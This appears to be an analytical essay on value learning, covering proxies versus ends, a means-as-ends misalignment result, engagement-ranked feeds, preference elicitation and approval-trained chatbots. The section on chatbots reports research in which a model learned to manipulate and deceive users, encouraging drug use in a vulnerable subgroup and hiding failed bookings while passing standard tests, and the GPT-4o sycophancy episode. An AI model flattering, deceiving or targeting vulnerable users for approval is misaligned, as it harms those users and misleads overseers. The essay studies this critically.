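Some proxies clearly become values in their own right. A man who loves his dog may learn that its big eyes appeal to instincts that evolved for raising children. He will probably go on loving the dog, which he never mistook for a child. A value learner that concluded he "really" wanted a baby would be wrong.

Other desires end when a person learns the truth. Suppose a woman enjoys writing to a friend abroad, then discovers that a chatbot has been writing the replies. If she feels cheated and stops, she wanted contact with her friend, and the messages mattered because she thought they came from him. If she doesn't mind and keeps writing, she valued the messages themselves.

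Barrett leans toward the view that understanding can free people. In the 2010 interview, she says that humans are the one animal that can notice it is sitting on a plaster egg "and climb off". People can drop many beliefs this way, but urges can outlast the beliefs. Smith and Tasnádi describe how the psychologist Martin Seligman fell ill after eating steak with béarnaise sauce. He later worked out that he had probably caught the flu from a colleague, but years afterward he still couldn't bear the sauce.

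Seligman's aversion to béarnaise sauce rested on a false signal and persisted after he learned the signal was false. So a persistent craving doesn't prove that the person values its object. An assistant still shouldn't serve him the sauce, because he would hate it, but it could reasonably offer to help him get over the aversion.

A learner can get better evidence from informed choices in which the target is as easy to get as the substitute. Suppose a woman offered a peach or nothing takes the peach 90 times in 100. With β = 1, the peach is worth ln 9, or 2.20 points, to her, but the learner can't tell how much of that is taste. The learner then offers her a drink that tastes just like a peach. She takes it 90 times in 100 while she believes it is fruit juice, and 60 times in 100 once she knows it has no nutrients.

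value of the taste = ln(60 ÷ 40) = 0.41

value of the nourishment = 2.20 − 0.41 = 1.79

If she had still taken the drink 90 times, taste would have fully explained her choices. The learner should also offer her the peach and the drink together, at the same price. A woman who has just had dinner may choose the drink because she is already full, so her choice is weak evidence about whether she values nourishment in general.

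The same comparison would help with loneliness. If people remained lonely after hours with a feed or a companion chatbot, that would suggest they wanted company and not just its signals. They might also have remained lonely because the chatbot was a poor imitation. If they felt less lonely, they might have found a real substitute, or they might be like the woman who thought she was writing to her friend. The learner would need information about what they believed and whether they would have chosen a person if one had been available.

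### When a learner treats means as ends

A value learner can also mistake a means for an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may love vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she dislikes them, an assistant should look for healthier ice cream, but one that assumes she loves them will cook more vegetables.

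Marklund and colleagues show that this seemingly small mistake can have very bad results. Their example has three states: a common state worth 0, an unpleasant means worth −1, and an end worth a large amount M. The agent usually has to wait a long time in the common state before it can reach the means. From the means, it can either stay there or go on to the end, which returns it to the common state.

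Imagine a woman who loves having her friends to dinner but dislikes making the arrangements. On any ordinary day, she has a 1 in 100 chance of being able to start arranging a dinner. Arranging takes a day and is worth -1 point, and the dinner the next day is worth 100. A full cycle takes 102 days on average and gives her 99 points, or 0.97 a day.

Her assistant has seen her make arrangements willingly, so it wrongly gives them a reward of 5. With that reward, it calculates that going ahead with the dinner earns (5 + 100) ÷ 102, or 1.03 points a day, because another long wait follows, while arranging forever earns 5 aday. The assistant therefore keeps her making arrangements and never lets the dinner happen. She loses a point every day, which is the worst result any policy could give her.

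Marklund and colleagues describe the learner's mistake as a mixture of two quantities:

learned reward = (1 − w) × reward + w × value

A state's reward is what the state is worth in itself, while its value also includes what it is likely to lead to. For any fixed w above zero, however small, the agent provably gets stuck at the means if M is large enough and the means is hard enough to reach.

This mixture can arise from a common way of training on human feedback, in which people choose between short clips of behavior. The learner treats each choice as a judgment of only what happens in the clips, but people also consider what will probably happen next. When the clips are only one step long, the learner mistakes value for reward. Longer clips give it a mixture of the two.

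A real agent did something similar in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to cross a ladder to reach a key. The agent, trained on a learned reward, climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist meant to help people with obsessive-compulsive disorder resist their compulsions for longer and longer. If it had learned to value the first short successes for themselves, it might repeat them indefinitely, because a cured patient would stop coming.

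The proof covers only the three-state example, but much of social life meets its two conditions, an end that people can't reach often and a means they can repeat easily. An evening with friends may take weeks to arrange, while a phone can deliver notifications all night. A learner that valued notifications even modestly, because they sometimes lead to seeing people, could fill someone's evenings with them.

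Marklund and colleagues note that evolved rewards also often encode means, since rewarding progress speeds up learning. This may be why people enjoy food and play for their own sake. A person who enjoys sweetness without nourishment has the means without the end if the end is reproductive success, but the sweetness may itself be what she wants. The mathematics shows what happens when a learner confuses means with ends, but someone has to judge which of a person's goals are ends.

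### Supplying the pleasure or its usual source

What an assistant should do depends on which of these things a person values.

| What she values | If she craves something sweet | If she is lonely |
|---|---|---|
| The target | Fruit | A visit from a friend |
| The cue | A diet drink | A sitcom or a chatbot |
| The pleasure | Whatever pleases her as much | Whatever cheers her up as much |

A learner that had inferred hedonism would always act on the bottom row. It would treat the friend as a means to a pleasant evening and replace him if it found an easier or more reliable one. This is the reverse of the mistake with Alice's vegetables, because here the learner treats an end as a means. Correcting one mistake can cause the other, since a learner that always looked for a further goal behind people's choices would avoid serving Alice more vegetables but might conclude that nobody values their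 friends for their own sake.

Often the learner doesn't have to work out whether a person wants the substitute or the thing it imitates, because the real thing provides the pleasure too. A ripe peach is both nourishing and pleasant, and so is a good evening with a friend both company and pleasure, so a learner that is unsure can start with those. It has to choose only when the real thing is unavailable or much harder to get than the substitute, and in those cases the person's own choices may be hard to interpret. Someone who talks to a chatbot when she knows a friend is free gives fairly good evidence that she values the chatbot, but if she does it because nobody is free, her choice is almost no evidence of which she would prefer.

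## What happened when recommender systems and chatbots learned from engagement

Recommender systems and chatbots that learn from ratings are the closest widely used things to value learners. They test the prediction about hedonism only in part, because companies mostly train them to predict or raise engagement, not to infer what people value. According to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), Twitter's ranking in April 2023 relied on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a post or stay on it for at least two minutes. Such a system acts as if engagement were value, much as a learner that assumed near-rational choice would, but it doesn't model why people engage.

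The companies also want revenue, and most of them earn it from the time people spend on their products. When a feed serves someone badly, the company may have misunderstood what she wants, or it may have understood well enough and not cared.

### A host who refills the chips

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) rules out the second explanation by assuming a platform that aims only to benefit its users. In the model, the platform still harms them because it relies on their behavior to judge what is good for them.

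"The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want" compares a platform that optimizes for engagement to the host of a party where a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips without noticing. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl. That may be right, but the guest may also be hoping that someone will move the bowl out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be fine.

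The user in the model has an impulsive system 1 and a deliberate system 2, like Peysakhovich's dieters, and goes through a stream of posts. If a post appeals to system 1, she moves on to the next one automatically. If not, system 2 decides whether to stay. Three numbers describe the posts:

- **v** is the average value of a post to system 2 while it is still interested.
- **q** is the chance, after each post, that system 2 is still interested.
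- **p** is the chance that a post appeals to system 1, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness.

A fourth number, W, is what she could have gained in the same time by doing something else. While she is interested, she gains v − W per post, and this lasts for 1 ÷ (1 − q) posts on average. After that she gains nothing from the posts and loses W on each, until one of them fails to hook system 1. So on average:

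value of a visit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − p × W ÷ (1 − p)

length of a visit = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

System 2 knows about system 1, and she opens the app only if the value of a visit isn't negative.

Suppose the woman with the phone and the novel gets 1.4 points from each post while she is interested, and could get 1 point from her novel in the same time. With q at 0.9, her interest lasts 10 posts on average.

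| Moreishness (p) | Posts after she has had enough | Length of a visit | Value of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 13 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | 0 |
| 0.81 | 4.3 | She stays away | −0.3 if she came |

A company that tested different versions and kept the one with the longest visits would settle on 0.8, where the app is worth nothing to her. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that this always happens when moreishness is the only thing the platform can change. If the company went slightly further, she would quit altogether, so it would see her use rise steadily and then drop to zero. This may be why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users. Becker and Murphy used a stock of past consumption to explain abrupt quitting, but here it happens without one because she can decide whether to open the app but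 not when to stop.

The company couldn't tell from the length of her visits that anything was wrong. If it had instead found posts that kept her interested for 14 items, with no moreishness, her visits would also average 14 posts, but each visit would be worth 5.6 points.

Posts with more impulsive appeal can also be better posts. Suppose that v rises by 0.04 for every 0.1 added to p. The value of a visit then rises from 4 points at a p of 0 to 5 points at 0.5, before falling to zero at about 0.88, where visits are longest. If a company removed everything with impulsive appeal, each visit would be worth one point less to her than at a p of 0.5.

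Like Peysakhovich, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that system 2's preferences are the real ones. They also assume that the user estimates the value of a visit correctly. A naive user would keep opening an app that left her worse off, and might never quit.

If a user opens an app deliberately but stays on it impulsively, her return visits are better evidence of what she values than the time she spends on it. Milli and colleagues mention a 2024 recommender, by Arpit Agarwal and colleagues, that uses the timing of people's returns to infer what they value. This would work less well for someone who checks her phone out of habit, because her returns are impulsive too.

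### The effort of correcting a feed

A user who notices that a recommender system has inferred her preferences incorrectly can try to correct it by refusing the content that tempts her. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, worked out when this is worth the effort. In one example, a woman plays music while she works. Calm music is best for her, but songs by a singer she likes distract her and keep her listening longer. The platform is designed to maximize her listening time, so it plays the singer.

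If listeners who want calm music are common enough, a little resistance will change the platform's mind. If they are rare, she has to turn the singer down every time until the platform recognizes what she is after, and she loses some enjoyment with each refusal. This pays off only if she looks far enough ahead:

recommendations ahead > r(calm) ÷ (r(calm) − r(singer))

where r is the reward she gets from each kind of music. If calm music is worth 5 points and the singer 4, she has to plan more than 5 recommendations ahead. If the singer is worth 4.8, she has to plan more than 25 ahead, since she gives up nearly as much as she stands to gain. Someone with a shorter horizon plays the singer every time.

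A small, deliberate signal makes this easier. Suppose the singer holds her attention twice as long as calm music does, and the platform adds a button for showing disinterest, which takes her half a point of effort to press. In Shirali's formula, the threshold then falls from 5 recommendations to 3.5. She can also listen to the singer now and then without misleading the platform, because she can now show her disinterest with the button instead of by refusing.

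The model assumes that users know exactly what each item is worth to them and that the platform knows how each kind of user behaves. Even under these favorable assumptions, users who give the future little weight are the least able to correct their feeds. A value learner would therefore get the least correction from the people whose behavior is the worst guide to their values.

### What happens when people leave

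In experiments that get people to give up social media for a while, those who stop don't appear less happy, and some appear happier, according to a summary by Kleinberg and colleagues. If time on a platform measured its value, they should feel worse. In the best-known experiment, Hunt Allcott and other economists paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who left reported slightly better well-being and knew less about the news, and afterwards they used Facebook less than people who had stayed.

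This result counts against the view that people scroll because it makes them happy. But it doesn't show that Facebook was worthless to them, since people also value following the news, and they did less of that without Facebook.

Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found a different problem with inferring how much people value a product from how much they use it. They asked college students about quitting TikTok or Instagram. On average, students wanted payment to quit while the other students stayed, but would have paid to have everyone quit, including themselves.

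This can happen without any weakness of will. Suppose that using an app is worth 1 point to a student while her friends are on it, that being the only one off it is worth −3, and that a world in which nobody uses it is worth 2. She would want 4 points to quit by herself, but would give up 1 point to have everybody quit. Her choice to stay is sensible, so correcting for temptation would not change what a learner infers from it. The learner would be right that she prefers using the app to missing out, but wrong if it concluded that she is glad the app exists. Records of individual use can't show that she would prefer a world without the app, because no individual can choose that option.

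The student's motive isn't pleasure in any obvious sense either. A hedonist could say she is avoiding the pain of exclusion, but an assistant that tried to help by making the app more enjoyable would leave her in the same trap.

### An audit of Twitter

Milli and colleagues tested whether ranking tweets by engagement shows people what they say they want. Over two weeks in February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm picked for each of 806 American users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users read both sets, mixed together, and answered questions about every tweet.

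The comparison with recent tweets matters because an angry feed may only reflect a user's choice to follow angry accounts. The algorithm's tweets were angrier than the recent ones by 0.47 standard deviations, and sadder and more anxious by a little over 0.2. They also made readers feel angrier (0.27), more anxious (0.12) and slightly sadder (0.09). For political tweets, the effect on readers' anger was 0.37.

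Readers also felt happier, by 0.12 standard deviations. Milli and colleagues had predicted that the algorithm would make people happier and less angry, sad or anxious. They reasoned that a company tests its rankings for whether people come back, and that people come back to what makes them feel good. This prediction was the only one of their five main hypotheses that the results didn't support.

When users were asked about each tweet whether they wanted to see tweets like it, they rated the algorithm's choices very slightly higher overall (0.06), but its political choices lower (−0.18). Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with a chronological feed. So for politics, at least, what people did conflicted with what they said they wanted. For everything else, the algorithm did no harm by this measure and perhaps a little good.

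The participants were younger than Twitter users in general, and reading twenty tweets one by one for a survey isn't much like scrolling. The audit also compared the feeds at only one point in time. If people learn to post what the algorithm rewards, posts in the chronological feed become angrier too, and the comparison understates the algorithm's effect.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's tweets by that person's own answers. The new feeds were happier and less angry, sad and anxious. They were also less partisan, but mostly because they dropped tweets from the other political side. They contained less hostility toward the reader's own side but about as much toward the other side, so people's considered answers were also biased, toward their own political side.

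The direction of that bias seems to depend on the subject. Amanda Agan and colleagues found that ranking Facebook posts by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group, while ranking by stated preference showed them fewer. Many people may be ashamed to favor their own race but content to favor their own party. If so, a learner that treated all deliberate choices as reliable and all impulsive ones as errors would roughly correct for racial bias but leave partisan bias unchanged.

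### Feeds built from what people say

Platforms rarely ask people what they want to see, and people aren't especially good at saying it. Some recent studies have looked at what happens when researchers do ask.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 each spent one minute with a made-up feed of eight posts. They then each divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources, but hadn't engaged with them any more than with unreliable ones. One participant said that liking a single conspiracy post had once brought them many similar posts they didn't want.

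The study can't show how common this gap is, because the researchers excluded people without one. They also asked participants to build a feed for an invented person, partly so that participants would worry less about looking good. The feeds they built resembled a ranking by engagement even less than random orderings did. But people may be more high-minded when choosing news for someone else than for themselves.

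Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, asked 400 people to write a description of a feed they would like. Half of them then answered a language model's questions about the feed's purpose, its topics and the qualities they wanted in a post. The other half got written advice and tried again. The researchers built feeds from each person's first and second descriptions, using real posts from the social network Bluesky.

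Of those interviewed, 48 percent preferred the feed from the interview, 29 percent preferred the one from their first description, and 23 percent had no preference. Written advice alone made no reliable difference. The first descriptions often left out something important. One person who asked for sports news got a feed full of soccer, and mentioned American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts only when interviewed.

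This is a modest success. Neither feed came from an engagement algorithm, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer an interview-based feed to the ones they have now. Some people who disliked the interview-based feed found it repetitive. The interview also made people rate posts lower, even posts in the feed based on their first description, perhaps because they had thought harder about what they wanted. A value learner that interviewed people would have the same effect, and would have to work out whether the interview had revealed standards they already held or raised those standards.

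In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), participants adjusted sliders for values such as tradition, caring, wealth and pleasure, and a program re-ranked their Twitter feeds to match. Among the 47 people who could use all 19 sliders, the new order had a correlation of only 0.06 with Twitter's, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. Participants' settings tended to match the values they had reported in a questionnaire. But across the whole experiment, when participants saw the re-ranked feed next to Twitter's without labels, they identified it only 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They were asked to recognize the re-ranked feed, not to say whether they liked it better.

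### Chatbots that learn from approval

People can approve of something in the moment and regret it later, as they can with a cigarette. A thumbs-up can therefore mislead a value learner, even though it looks like better evidence than a click because the user has stopped to give an opinion.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on the approval of simulated users. A second language model played the users, talking with the first model and rating its replies. The researchers trained the first model to produce more replies like those that got a thumbs-up, and repeated the process several times.

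One of the simulated users, Pedro, was recovering from methamphetamine addiction and struggling to get through his work. After training, the model told him to take a small hit of meth to get through the week. Before this training, the model had already had ordinary safety training and almost never gave advice like that.

Pedro has two desires, to use the drug and to stay off it, and his rating reflects whichever is stronger when he gives it. The researchers set up these simulated users to reward encouragement, so the model predictably learned to encourage them. The result was more worrying when only 2 percent of users rewarded encouragement and the rest rewarded sensible advice. The model learned to identify the 2 percent using hints in what it knew about them, such as signs that a user was gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. It encouraged harmful behavior in those users and treated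 nearly everybody else well. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original.

Gorman and Armstrong's simulated recommender did something similar with videos, using knowledge of people's weaknesses to get more views. In the present case, nobody gave the model a list of weaknesses, and it found the useful ones while learning to please people.

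Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding safety examples reduced the harm very little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Williams and colleagues also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some tasks. But in one task, where the chatbot had learned to lie about failed travel bookings, it stopped lying and started talking users out of their trips. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so this kind of justification is weak evidence that a system serves the user's welfare.

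Williams and colleagues acknowledge that all their users were simulated. The experiment shows what training on approval will do if some people reward harmful advice, but not how many people reward it.

A milder version happened to real users in 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. Because the update included several changes at once, nobody can say how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

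When OpenAI tested the update with a small group of users, they seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes an earlier statement that attributed the problem to having "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI had plenty of feedback. Its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. But more ratings couldn't correct for the bias toward flattery, because most people like being flattered.

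### Juries and addictive design

On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The verdict came a day after another in New Mexico that campaigners also celebrated (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). In June, a judge refused to overturn the $6 million Los Angeles verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*; MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta has since appealed, disputing the finding that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

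That finding is about what a company did, and the appeal could still reverse it. If it stands, it supports the less innocent explanation of bad feeds, which Kleinberg and colleagues set aside. It is much weaker evidence about what a well-meaning learner would conclude, because a company can design for compulsion without misunderstanding what its users want.

### Whether these systems learned that people want pleasure

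The most direct evidence that recommender systems learned to favor pleasure comes from Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, who had a language model score the posts in people's ordinary Twitter feeds for how strongly each expressed the 19 values. Pleasure scored highest, at 8.86, followed by novelty at 7.13. Values focused on the self averaged 4.14, and those focused on other people or society averaged 1.55.

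The scores describe what the posts are about, not how readers felt or why they stopped to look, so they don't show that an algorithm trained on engagement inferred hedonism. The researchers also didn't score a feed without the algorithm, so the results may only reflect how much people post about having fun. And pleasure and novelty were two of the three values that the language model scored less accurately than individual human raters did.

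The Twitter audit did have such a comparison. If the algorithm had been tracking what people enjoy, it should have raised happiness and lowered anxiety. Instead, it raised both by the same amount, and anger by more than twice as much. Some people do enjoy being outraged, and the survey didn't measure that. But readers also said they wanted fewer political tweets like the ones the algorithm chose, which people don't usually say about things they enjoy.

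The ranking had learned to favor whatever holds attention, including jokes and good news as well as insults and alarming headlines, without needing to identify what these have in common. A value learner that used the ranking's scores as a reward function would conclude that people value having their attention held, whatever holds it. To infer hedonism, it would also have to assume that whatever holds people's attention pleases them, and the audit is evidence against that assumption.

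People still value some of what engagement-trained systems show them. Users in the audit slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, and self-control problems accounted for less than a third of social media use in the phone-limit experiments. When Jahanbakhsh and colleagues let people re-rank their own feeds, posts about caring, fairness and the welfare of others gained the most, by 4.47 points on average. But posts about the group of values that includes pleasure and novelty gained 3.83 points, so people mostly didn't use the re-ranking to see less fun content.
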